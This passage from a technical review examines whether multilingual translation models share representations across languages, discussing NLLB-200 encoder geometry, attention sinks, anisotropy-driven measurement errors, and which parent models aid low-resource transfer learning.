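| Different families, such as English and Chinese | 0.04 |

Language pairs from different families make up 82% of the total. Mathewson argues that the phonetic distances fail for these pairs because languages without common ancestors share almost no related words, so they are all about equally far apart. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the test cannot show whether the encoder captures more distant relationships.

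For closely related languages, the correlation stayed between 0.57 and 0.60 when the two languages used different scripts. The representations in NLLB-200's encoder thus partly reflect language family, as those in the 103-language model do. This may help transfer between related languages, but it is evidence against a strict interlingua.

Mathewson also tested pairs of concepts that some languages express with a single word. According to the database he used, 48 language families have languages with one word for both "hand" and "arm", and 52 have languages with one word for both "foot" and "leg". Across all 5,050 pairs of concepts, the representations were more similar if at least three families used one word for both. The difference was 1.41 standard deviations even when Mathewson counted only languages with separate words for the two concepts.

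This shows that the concept part reflects meaning and is not an arbitrary code. It is weaker evidence that the languages share a representation. The words for "hand" and "arm" appear in similar contexts in any language, so an encoder trained on only one language might well place them close together too.

For colours, the March version relied on a two-dimensional plot in which warm and cool colours lay on opposite sides, roughly as on a colour wheel. The revision tests a more specific idea, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 proposal that languages acquire basic colour words in a fixed order, beginning with black and white, then red, and ending with colours such as purple, pink and orange. The order of the 11 colour words along the direction in which they varied most closely matched the proposed order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 using the English sentence and 0.91 using bare words.

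Taking word length into account reduced the correlation to 0.70. The early colours are also more frequent words in many languages, so the direction may simply reflect frequency. With only 11 words, the two explanations are hard to separate.

### The unexplained third

Some of the residual is systematic. If a language's vector for "man" deviated from the additive prediction, its vector for "woman" tended to deviate in a similar direction. The cosine similarity between the residuals of related pairs averaged 0.17 with the English sentence and 0.23 for bare words, compared with about zero for unrelated pairs. If two residuals each consist of a common part and an unrelated part, the cosine is roughly the share of the common part, so about a fifth of the residual would be a shift shared by a group of related words, and most of it would be specific to individual words.

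This finding is more convincing than Mathewson's original evidence that relations between words are the same in every language. The March version compared differences such as "man" minus "woman" across languages and found an average cosine similarity of 0.84. But subtracting two words of the same language cancels the language shift, so the difference between any two distant concepts will point in a similar direction in every language. In the revision, unrelated pairs such as "stone" and "sleep" also scored high. Among pairs matched for distance and part of speech, related ones scored 0.82 and unrelated ones 0.78.

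A residual can reflect a real difference in meaning. If a language uses one word for both "hand" and "arm", that word differs in meaning from English "hand", and a good representation should preserve the difference. Other residuals are faults in the representation. The differences between concepts followed the common pattern more closely in the 40 high-resource languages (average similarity 0.89) than in the other 95 (0.80), which have the most to gain from shared structure.

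Lack of space is an unlikely cause. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, prove that the number of dimensions needed to represent $L$ languages well grows only with the logarithm of $L$. They require every language to have the same arrangement of concepts, and translations to be strongly aligned. Their proof constructs a purely additive space, in which a concept vector $z_c$ of length one and a language vector $u_\ell$ of length $r$ occupy separate dimensions:

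$$x_{c,\ell}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,(z_c\oplus u_\ell)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one vector is appended to the other. There is no residual, and strong alignment holds as long as the language vectors are closer to each other than any two concepts are. As few as 30 extra dimensions would be enough for 7,000 languages. The proof shows that such a space exists, but not that training would find it. Bafna and colleagues blame the losses seen in real multilingual models on training data and conditions.

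### Partial separability

Mathewson's results support separability better than the other two meanings of "interlingua". Subtracting one vector per language removes much of the language's influence and makes the concept easier to recognise. The separation is only partial, because the residual still contains shifts specific to a language and a group of words, which a classifier might use to identify the language. The results provide little evidence about interchangeability, since Mathewson only measured the encoder's vectors and did not change them to test the effect on the decoder's output.

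Earlier studies tested the idea of a constant shift between languages in other models. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) averaged the difference between English and German vectors over 5,000 sentence pairs, added it to each English vector, and checked whether the nearest German sentence was the translation. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) used the same arithmetic to translate single words, subtracting one language's average vector and adding another's.

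In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) shifted the internal vectors of XLM-R, a language model that fills in missing words, from one language's average to another's while the model was running. They also confined the vectors to the directions in which the second language varies. The share of predicted tokens from the second language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the share from the first language's fell from 75% to 21%. The shift between languages therefore helps determine which language XLM-R writes.

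In NLLB-200 the decoder gets the output language from its own tag, so it may have little use for the source-language shift. This could be tested by subtracting the shift from the encoder's output and having the decoder translate the result. If translation quality held up, that would show the decoder does not need the shift. A drop would be harder to interpret, because it could have either of two causes. Hämmerl and colleagues warn that subtracting language averages might remove information the decoder needs, or "break the link" between encoder and decoder by producing vectors unlike any the decoder received in training.

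Mathewson's results also come from a single model, which learned partly by imitating a much larger version of NLLB-200 with 54.5 billion parameters. A bigger encoder might separate concept and language more cleanly, or have more room for details specific to each language. Mathewson proposes repeating the measurements on the 1.3- and 3.3-billion-parameter versions. Mathewson also proposes using words taken from full sentences in each language, which would avoid both the English frame and the ambiguity of bare words.

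## How measurements of shared representations can mislead

Much of the evidence for shared representations comes from measuring values inside a model, and a poorly chosen measure can exaggerate sharing or hide it. Three papers from 2026 illustrate this. The first found that most of NLLB-200's cross-attention goes to tokens without content. The second applied four measures of sharing to the same language models and got conflicting answers. The third compared models whose English word embeddings matched closely but whose deeper layers differed. Only the first paper studied a translation model, so applying the other two papers' findings to translation is an inference.

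### Attention to the end of the sentence

Researchers often use cross-attention weights to see which source words a translation model draws on. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, had the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 translate 1,000 English sentences into four African languages. They added up the attention to each type of source token across all decoding steps, layers and attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer). The table gives each type's share of the total.

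| Source tokens | Swahili | Kikuyu | Somali | Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-sentence and other special tokens | 78.1% | 86.6% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| Punctuation | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Language tags | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Content tokens | 16.5% | 9.4% | 13.3% | 9.2% |

Tokens without content received 83% to 91% of the attention, and most of that went to the end-of-sentence token. In a test on 200 sentences, with translation into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, these tokens received 80% to 83%. The source language was always English, so the experiment does not show whether the share is similar for other source languages.

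An attention sink is a token that draws a lot of attention without being relevant. Sinks arise because softmax weights always sum to one, so a head cannot give every source token a weight of zero. Suppose a source sentence has three words, each with a score of 0. Each word gets a third of the attention, and the head passes the average of their value vectors to the decoder. If the sentence also has an end token with a score of 4, that token gets $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or 95%, of the attention. If its value vector is close to zero, the head passes on almost nothing.

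Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that a German-to-English transformer can reduce the source sentence's influence by attending to the end token, whose value vectors had almost zero length in every head. This is useful when the next word depends mainly on the translation so far, as "gentlemen" does after "ladies and". Most of the attention went to the end token or the final punctuation mark for 49% of prepositions and similar words, but only 12% of verbs. In one of five training runs, the punctuation mark took over the end token's role, so the mechanism seems to require a token that occurs in nearly every sentence, but not a specific one.

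Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found similar value vectors in the multilingual model M2M. In the German-to-English model, they also measured how much of each cross-attention layer's output came from the source and how much from the translation so far. The more attention the end token received, the more the output depended on the translation so far.

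Two studies of language models support the explanation based on softmax. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) analysed a task in which a model must output the average of earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero otherwise. Ran-Milo proved that a single softmax layer can do this accurately only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token whenever there is no trigger, while a layer whose weights need not sum to one can do it without such a sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained language models of up to one billion parameters with attention weights that did not have to sum to one, and no sinks appeared. Both studies concern self-attention, but softmax also forces cross-attention weights to sum to one.

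### Filtering out the sink

Mutisya and Mugane remove the sink by setting the weights of tokens without content to zero and rescaling the rest. With $a$ for the attention weights at one decoding step, and $m_i$ equal to 1 for content tokens and 0 for others, the filtered weights are

$$a_i^{*}=\frac{a_i m_i}{\sum_j a_j m_j}$$

Suppose the source is "The dogs sleep." and the end token gets 80% of the attention, the full stop 3%, the language tag 2%, "the" 3%, "dogs" 9% and "sleep" 3%. The three words together get 15%, so after filtering, "dogs" has 60% and the other two have 20% each.

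The filtered weights can be informative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used attention to link each target word to a source word and compared the links with human annotations. Ignoring the end token and the final punctuation mark reduced the error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%. But filtering hides how much the model used the source. If the three words in the example had together received 0.15% of the attention, in the same proportions, the filtered weights would be identical.

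According to Mutisya and Mugane, filtering raises "similarity" from 36.7% to 70.7%, so unfiltered attention understates similarity by almost half. It would be easy to take this as similarity between languages, but the score compares a sentence's average attention $\bar a$ with a uniform spread $u$ over its $n$ tokens:

$$\cos(\bar a,u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert\bar a\rVert}$$

If every step looked like the example, the score would rise from 0.51 for all six tokens to 0.87 for the three words. Removing a large peak makes almost any set of weights more even, so the increase is not evidence that languages share anything.

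Several of the paper's figures also conflict. Content tokens receive 9% to 17% of the attention in the table but 30% to 35% in the section that validates the filter. Language tags receive about 2% in the table but 40% to 45% later in the paper. The reported entropies, which measure how widely attention is spread, are 6.5 to 6.9 bits, but the source sentences average 22.4 tokens, which limits the average entropy to about 4.5 bits. The paper also describes attention as more diffuse when the model generates its own translation than when it receives the human one, although its score indicates the opposite (53.8% compared with 70.7%).

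These conflicts undermine the paper's comparisons between languages, such as its claim that attention is spread most widely for Somali because Somali puts the verb last. Its finding that the end token dominates is more credible because Ferrando's two studies showed the same mechanism in other translation models.

Attention sinks are a problem for studies that treat raw attention weights as links between words or average them to compare languages. They do not affect BLEU scores and hardly affect measurements of the encoder's output, such as the SVCCA results for 103 languages or the study of words in NLLB-200. Context vectors should also be less affected, because a sink with a near-zero value vector adds little to them.

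### Anisotropy

Similarity scores can mislead because of anisotropy, the tendency of representations to cluster in a narrow cone. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, mostly because they share a large first coordinate. If the average vector is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured this effect in 21 language models from the BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and OPT families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Only OPT had no explicit multilingual training. In the layers with the most sharing, random pairs of token vectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.86 and 0.99, so a similarity of 0.9 between translations would mean little there.

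In ten of the models, two directions also held at least 98% of the variance at the layer the researchers examined, although the vectors had between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions. A measure that keeps only the directions with the most variance would ignore nearly all the others.

### Four measures of sharing

Holmström and colleagues used 1,012 sentences, each available in ten languages, to compare four measures. All four range from 0 to 1.

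CKA compares the similarities between sentences in one language with those between their translations. For sentence vectors $X$ and $Y$, with each language's average subtracted, it is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) measures how strongly each coordinate's values for sentences in one language correlate with its values for their translations. It is the average of the absolute values of these correlations over all coordinates.

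GMM dominance is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own language's. To compute it, the method keeps the directions that together hold 98% of the variance, then fits a Gaussian to each language's tokens.

ILO, or interlingual local overlap, finds the five nearest neighbours of each token in the full space. For each language, $B$ is the share of tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages, and $R$ is the share of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens:

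$$\text{ILO}=\frac{2BR}{B+R}$$

With 10,000 tokens per language, $R$ is probably close to 1 in most multilingual models, so the score mainly reflects $B$. An ILO of 0.44 would then mean that about 28% of tokens have such mixed neighbours. ILO does not check whether the neighbours have the same meaning, so it does not test even weak alignment.

The table gives the scores of five models. "Transfer" is a model's average score on five tasks, such as answering questions about a text, when the model is trained on English examples and tested in other languages. "Directions" is the number of directions needed to capture 98% of the variance.

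| Model | GMM dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |

The measures differ most on XGLM. It shares as little as OPT by GMM dominance, but it shares slightly more than BLOOM by ILO, and it transfers much better than OPT.

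To find out why, Holmström's team trained probes to identify the language of a representation. In the models with high GMM dominance, probes using only the two main directions did no better than chance in the middle layers, while probes using the remaining directions were right at least 96% of the time. GMM dominance was high because the measure had discarded the directions that distinguish languages. In XGLM, the measure kept about 1,700 directions, which still identified the language, so it showed no sharing.

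After BLOOM-560M was trained to follow instructions, the number of directions fell from 20 to 2 and GMM dominance rose from 0.21 to 0.84, but ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37.

CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models, which may be because it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. This is more likely than the explanation Holmström and colleagues suspect, that the component common to all vectors inflates CKA, because CKA removes that component by subtracting the averages.

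### Which measure predicts transfer

The researchers then tested how well each measure predicts transfer across the 21 models. The third column of the table shows the results with model size held constant. The fourth gives the number of tasks on which the correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For the last column, they shuffled the transfer scores only among models of the same family. A low p-value there means that the link is not due only to differences between families.

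| Measure | Rank correlation | With size held constant | Significant tasks | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

Only ILO passes all the checks. Its advantages are that it uses every direction and depends on which tokens are closest, not on how close they are. Subtracting the overall average vector changed its highest score in any model by at most 0.010. When the researchers applied ILO to sentence averages, however, the change was as large as 0.127, so anisotropy can still affect nearest-neighbour measures.

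The case for ILO is weaker than it looks in the table, because no test controls for size and family together. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO rises with each increase in model size, and larger models usually transfer better too, so size could explain the link between ILO and transfer within these families. In XGLM, however, the largest model has the family's lowest ILO (0.24) but its best transfer score (0.60), and the correlation within the family is −0.10. Leaving out OPT lowers the overall correlation from 0.90 to 0.78.

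Comparing languages within one model avoids the problem of size. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with a higher ILO tended to transfer better, with a median correlation of 0.68. But ANC between each language and English correlated with transfer at least as strongly, with a median of 0.77. ILO therefore has no clear advantage over ANC for comparisons within a single model, which most of the translation studies make. The amount of training data per language could explain both correlations, since more data may improve both mixing and transfer.

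### Consequences for the translation studies

If translation encoders behave like these language models, anisotropy is mainly a problem for uncorrected cosine similarities, such as those that rise through NLLB-200's layers in Mathewson's word study. Results based on nearest neighbours, such as those of Ebing and colleagues, should be more reliable because they compare a translation with the alternatives. Anisotropy does not affect BLEU scores, which are computed from the output text.

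SVCCA keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. This rule already makes its trends across layers hard to interpret, and it is almost the same as the rule that made GMM dominance misleading. If a few directions held most of the variance in the upper layers of Kudugunta's encoder, SVCCA would have compared the languages on those directions alone. This is speculative, because SVCCA was applied to sentence averages in an encoder and GMM dominance to tokens in language models. Reporting the number of directions kept at each layer would help settle this.

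The probes also show that representations of different languages can mix locally and still be identifiable by language. Probes using all directions identified the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model, including layers with high ILO. A successful language probe is therefore poor evidence against alignment, though it counts against a strict interlingua.

### Matching embeddings, different deeper layers

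Agreement in one part of a model need not extend to the rest. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. The study used 40 small language models with the same design and 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, French or Persian.

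Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English words and phrases on 50 contrasts, such as red and white. For each contrast, $u$ is the direction from one end to the other, and the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is the average difference in position over the set $C$ of test items:

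$$D=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w\in C}\big|\langle x_w^a,u^a\rangle-\langle x_w^b,u^b\rangle\big|$$

Two English-only models also disagree if they start training from different random parameters. After Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted this disagreement, the excess averaged 0.014 for embeddings and 0.386 for the contextual representations in the transformer layers, with a peak in the middle layers. Fitting the rotation directly to the contextual representations gave the same result, so a poor match between coordinates does not explain the excess.

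The contrast between embeddings and the contextual representations in deeper layers is smaller in relative terms. English-only models already disagreed by about 0.13 on embeddings and 2.7 on contextual representations, so the second language increased disagreement by about 11% and 14% respectively. On another measure, which compares each item's 25 nearest neighbours, the second language increased disagreement more for embeddings (0.029) than for contextual representations (0.015).

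The second language also may not have caused the excess. In one comparison, both models received 1,500 steps of English training, but the bilingual model had another 1,500 steps in its second language. In the other, both had 3,000 steps in total, but the bilingual model saw half as much English. The researchers argue that these comparisons rule out English exposure and total training as sole explanations. But each comparison controls for only one of them, so the excess could come from more total training in the first and less English in the second.

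Longer training is a plausible cause of the excess disagreement in the comparison with equal English. The normal disagreement between English-only models rose from 2.26 after 1,500 steps to 3.20 after 3,000. The median excess in that comparison was much smaller than this rise, at 0.16, or 0.18 when the models read different English documents. Comparing an English-only model after 1,500 steps with another after 3,000 would show how much of the excess comes from longer training.

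The study still gives good reason not to judge a whole model by its embeddings or by the words used to align it. The same caution applies to translation models, because when Kudugunta and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, the embeddings hardly changed while the later layers changed considerably. SVCCA also finds the best-matching directions and scores them on the same sentences. Scoring them on new sentences, as Mukherjee's team did with new words, would be a stricter test.

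Comparisons between languages inside one model, such as Mathewson's, avoid the error introduced by a rotation between separately trained models. If two languages share representations, learning one should affect how the model represents the other, so a real effect of the second language would not be evidence against a shared space.

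## Which parent models help a low-resource language

A child model's gain in BLEU is evidence of sharing that does not depend on any similarity score. If parameters trained on French-to-English text improve translation from Uzbek, something in them must be useful for both. Researchers have tried many kinds of parents, including some trained on scrambled text or on languages the child never uses, and most helped. Researchers disagree about whether to choose a parent for its relatedness to the child's language, its corpus size or the vocabulary it shares with the child.

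### A French parent for four languages

*Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Zoph, Yuret and colleagues, 2016) introduced parent-child transfer to neural translation. The parent, an LSTM model with attention, learned to translate French into English from text with 300 million English words. The children also translated into English, so they kept the parent's English embeddings, which the researchers froze. The source language was new, so each Uzbek word, for example, started with the embedding of a randomly chosen French word.

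| Child's source language | English words in training text | BLEU without transfer | BLEU with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.0 million | 16.8 | 21.3 |
| Turkish | 1.4 million | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| Uzbek | 1.8 million | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Urdu | 0.2 million | 5.2 | 13.8 |

For Uzbek, the researchers also unfroze the parent one part at a time. With everything frozen, the score on the development set was 0.0. Retraining only the source embeddings raised it to 7.7, even though Uzbek, unlike French, puts the verb last. Also retraining the encoder, the decoder's LSTM and the attention raised it to 15.0. Unfreezing the English embeddings as well lowered it to 13.7, probably because the child could learn less about English words from its small corpus than the parent had already learned.

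Some of the gain may come from better English. A parent trained only as a language model on the English half of the corpus raised the Uzbek child's score to 12.9 BLEU, achieving more than half of the gain from the French parent. A parent trained to copy English sentences lowered the score to 5.3.

To test the effect of language relatedness, Zoph and colleagues trained a Spanish-to-English child on 2.5 million words. It scored 16.4 without transfer, 29.8 with a German parent and 31.0 with a French parent. The two parents were trained on equal amounts of text. Having a parent mattered far more than having the more closely related one.

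Another experiment used an artificial child language, made by randomly reassigning the words of French, so that "internationale" might become "pomme". Its grammar was identical to that of the parent language, French, but its spelling gave no clue to what a word meant. Transfer raised its score by 6.7 BLEU, compared with 4.3 for Uzbek. The comparison is rough because the two child languages had different training text, and the Uzbek figure appears to mix two test sets (the Uzbek gain in the main results is 3.7).

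### Switching the training corpus

Kocmi and Bojar (2018), in *Trivial Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, used a simpler method. They trained a transformer on the parent's corpus, then continued training it on the child's corpus without freezing or resetting anything. The only preparation was a shared subword vocabulary, built from equal amounts of parent and child text. Their main child language was Estonian, with 0.8 million sentence pairs. Each parent in the table translated between English and the language named, in the same direction as the child.

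| Parent's language | Sentence pairs | English to Estonian | Estonian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parent | – | 17.03 | 21.74 |
| Finnish | 2.8 million | 19.74 | 24.18 |
| Russian | 12.6 million | 20.09 | 23.54 |
| Czech | 40.1 million | 20.41 | – |

Czech and Russian were better parents than Finnish for English-to-Estonian translation, even though Finnish is the only close relative of Estonian among the three and Russian uses a different alphabet. Kocmi and Bojar took this to suggest that corpus size matters more than relatedness. But Finnish also had the smallest corpus, so these results only show that more data can make up for a lack of relatedness. For Estonian-to-English translation, Finnish was a better parent than Russian with less than a quarter of the data.

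Transfer helped most when the child model had very little training text. With 10,000 sentence pairs, English-to-Estonian translation scored 1.95 without a parent and 12.46 with the Finnish parent. With 100,000 pairs and a parent, it scored 17.61, slightly more than a model trained on all 800,000 pairs without a parent.

Parents that had trained for longer were generally better. In the doctoral thesis *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, Kocmi (2019) measured this with a Czech parent and an Estonian child limited to 100,000 sentence pairs. The child scored 8.16 without transfer. Its best score was 12.98 with a parent trained for 25,000 steps and 16.86 with one trained for 1.6 million. More than half of the gain came from the first 2% of the parent's training.

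### Relatedness against corpus size

Stap calls the findings on relatedness "somewhat contradictory". The best evidence that relatedness helps comes from Dabre, Nakagawa and Kazawa (2017), in *An Empirical Study of Language Relatedness for Transfer Learning*. They used web text and trained each parent on roughly half a billion to five billion sentence pairs. All the models translated into English. The table compares the gain from a parent in the child's own language group with the gain from the best of the other parents tried.

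| Child | Parent from the same group | Gain in BLEU | Best other parent | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | Hindi | +0.57 | German | −0.38 |
| Malayalam | Hindi | +2.80 | German | +1.89 |
| Punjabi | Hindi | +2.41 | French | +0.80 |
| Luxembourgish | German | +8.58 | Hindi | +6.44 |
| Javanese | Indonesian | +2.47 | German | +1.10 |
| Sundanese | Indonesian | +1.10 | Hindi | +0.41 |
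| Kazakh | Turkish | +0.48 | Hindi | +0.40 |

Hindi was the best parent for all three Indian languages even though it had less data than French, German or Russian. Dabre and colleagues concluded that corpus size stops mattering beyond a certain point. Their conclusion is compatible with Kocmi and Bojar's results, since the Finnish corpus Kocmi and Bojar used, at 2.8 million sentence pairs, was probably far below that point.

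Common descent cannot explain all of these gains, because Malayalam is a Dravidian language and Hindi is not. Common spelling cannot explain them all either, because Dabre and colleagues, like Zoph's team, assigned the parent's source embeddings to the child at random. The benefit may come from similar grammar or from Indian websites covering similar subjects.

Kocmi tried to vary relatedness and corpus size separately. The parent models trained on English–Czech text in which a fixed letter substitution had changed some of the words in both languages. The child model trained on 100,000 unaltered English–Czech sentence pairs and scored 7.17 BLEU without a parent. The table gives the child's score with each parent.

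| Words left intact | 2 million pairs | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18.11 | 20.46 | 21.81 | 22.10 |
| 50% | 16.76 | 19.63 | 19.13 | 19.61 |
| 0% | 15.09 | 16.83 | 17.91 | 18.25 |

Corpus size and relatedness both matter. A parent with no intact words needed 5 million sentence pairs to match a half-intact parent with 2 million. When the half-intact parent had 5 million, even 20 million pairs were not enough to match it. Kocmi concludes that a much larger corpus can outweigh relatedness, but the table only partly supports this.

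Spelling is also the only aspect of relatedness that the experiment varies. The substitution leaves word order and word use unchanged, so the grammar is the same in every row. The intact words are ordinary English–Czech training data. With 80% of words intact, the three larger parents translated better before training on the child's corpus than after.

A parent model can help a child model even if it is not a usable translator itself. Kocmi trained a parent on 117 million sentence pairs between English and a mixture of eight languages, without language tags, so its output language was more or less random. Its Estonian child models scored 20.72 from English and 24.76 into English, compared with 20.07 and 23.35 for those with a Czech parent. The mixture included Finnish, which is closely related to Estonian, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the higher scores.

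Gheini and May (2019), in *A Universal Parent Model for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation Transfer*, wanted a single parent model that would be ready for any new language in an emergency. They trained it to translate 19 languages into English, converting all text to Latin letters, and tested it on five other languages. The table compares it with French parent models.

| Child | Child's sentence pairs | No parent | French, 2 million pairs | French, 11 million pairs | 19 languages, 2 million pairs |
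|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 60,000 | 24.93 | 26.83 | 27.52 | 27.35 |
| Hindi | 35,000 | 2.39 | 6.77 | 7.10 | 9.10 |
| Lithuanian | 43,000 | 10.91 | 12.56 | 13.81 | 13.82 |
| Finnish | 20,000 | 4.19 | 7.60 | 7.96 | 8.52 |
| Estonian | 10,000 | 2.91 | 5.71 | 5.83 | 6.49 |

The universal parent did at least as well as a French parent with over five times as much data for every child language except Romanian, which is close to French. Variety seems to matter more here than size. However, the universal parent's 19 languages included relatives of several children, such as Bengali for Hindi and Hungarian for Finnish and Estonian. Its vocabulary also split Finnish words into fewer pieces, but this is a minor factor, because giving the smaller French parent the same vocabulary hardly changed the Finnish score and raised the Hindi score only to 7.18.

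### Parents with little in common with the child

Kocmi and Bojar also tested parents that had English on the opposite side from the child. Estonian-to-English translation scored 21.74 BLEU without transfer, 22.75 with an English-to-Finnish parent and 24.18 with a Finnish-to-English parent. The English-to-Finnish parent therefore gave about 40% of the gain that the Finnish-to-English parent did. The encoder and decoder shared their embeddings, so the child could still benefit from the parent's English embeddings.

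Even a parent trained on the child's own corpus in the opposite direction raised the score slightly, to 22.04, without any new text. Parents that had no language in common with the child, such as Spanish-to-Russian, raised it by 0.49 to 0.78. These parents were all trained on 10 million sentence pairs. Their gains did not follow vocabulary overlap: an Arabic-to-Russian parent had trained only 6% of the subwords in the shared vocabulary and a Spanish-to-French parent 34%, but their gains were almost identical (0.49 and 0.50). Only the Arabic-to-Russian gain was not statistically significant. The Russian-to-English parent, with a slightly larger corpus, raised the score by 1.80, so having a language in common with the child clearly helps.

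Kocmi then damaged the corpus of an English-to-Czech parent to see what an English-to-Estonian child needed from it.

| Change to the parent's corpus | Parent's BLEU | Child's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.48 | 20.07 |
| Czech words sorted alphabetically | 2.29 | 19.45 |
| English words shuffled | 12.63 | 19.18 |
| Czech words shuffled | 2.78 | 19.16 |
| Words shuffled in both languages | 2.23 | 18.43 |
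| Sentences paired at random | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| No parent | – | 15.80 |

A parent trained without meaningful word order in either language still provided about 60% of the normal gain. Its low BLEU score is misleading, because such parents had learned to choose words. The parent trained on sorted Czech had a single-word score of 51.1, close to the undamaged parent's 53.8. A parent trained on randomly paired sentences could learn nothing about translation. It produced the same sentence for every input, and its child always produced the Estonian for "This is very important to us."

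Kocmi favors the explanation that much of the benefit comes from starting with trained rather than random parameters, whatever the parent's languages. The gains from unrelated language pairs support this, but they are small. The parent trained on random pairs clearly shows that not every kind of training is enough.

Freezing parts of a Czech parent model showed which parts an Estonian child model had to change. For translation into English, freezing the decoder raised the score from 23.35 to 23.95, while freezing the encoder lowered it to 20.61. For translation from English, freezing the decoder lowered the score most, from 20.07 to 18.76. The child can thus reuse the encoder or decoder that handles English, but has to adapt the one that handles the new language. Adapting only that part is not enough, since translation into English scored 13.21 when Kocmi trained the encoder and froze everything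 else.

### When a parent does harm

A parent with much less data than the child can make translation worse. Kocmi and Bojar used Slovak parents with 4.3 million sentence pairs for Czech children with 40.1 million. The score fell from 29.61 to 28.20 for translation into English and from 23.48 to 22.99 for translation out of English, although Czech and Slovak are very close. Estonian parents for Finnish children, which had 3.5 times as much data, raised the score in one direction and lowered it slightly in the other.

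A parent with a large corpus can also harm the child. In Dabre and colleagues' study, French had the most data of any parent but lowered the Marathi child's score by 1.62 BLEU. Marathi was one of the children with the most data, so it probably had less to gain from any parent.

Child models producing text in the parent's language is not a serious problem. When Kocmi trained an Estonian child model from a Czech parent, Czech made up less than 1% of the output after 3,000 steps.

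### Shared vocabulary and NLLB-200

Zoph and colleagues assigned embeddings at random, so they gained nothing from words shared by the parent and child languages. Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Transfer Learning across Low-Resource, Related Languages for Neural Machine Translation*, used this overlap with a related parent that was itself low-resource. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, found that subword overlap predicted useful partner languages for joint training much better than relative corpus size did.

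Gheini and May tested the effect of subword overlap by replacing the letters of French with random Chinese characters. They trained a parent on French and Romanian together, then fine-tuned it on Romanian alone. The fine-tuned model scored 27.77 with normal French and 27.42 with the altered French, while a model trained only on Romanian scored 24.93. Shared subwords therefore accounted for only about an eighth of the gain.

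Louchheim, Sotnichenko and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion for NLLB-200 in *Using Encipherment to Isolate Conditions for the Successful Fine-tuning*. They studied which auxiliary languages to add when fine-tuning the 600-million-parameter version for a low-resource language. They created languages the model had not been trained on, using ciphers that replace each token in its vocabulary with another.

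One experiment used two different ciphers on separate parts of the same corpus to create two languages with identical grammar but different words. Fine-tuning on both together improved chrF, a metric that resembles BLEU but compares sequences of characters, by less than one point over fine-tuning on each separately. Spanish and Czech hardly benefited. The gain was clearest for Wayuunaiki, a language of Colombia and Venezuela whose family is missing from NLLB-200.

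In the other experiment, they applied one cipher to two related languages, which preserved their common tokens. Now fine-tuning on both together often added more than five points. The gain was smaller for German and Dutch than for Spanish and Portuguese or Czech and Slovak. Louchheim and colleagues measured overlap by how far the token frequencies $P$ and $Q$ of two languages diverge:

$$D(P\parallel Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

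The divergence was 3.63 from German to Dutch, 2.26 from Spanish to Portuguese and 1.96 from Czech to Slovak. Across many pairs of European languages, the gain correlated at −0.47 with a symmetrical version of this measure, which therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in the gain.

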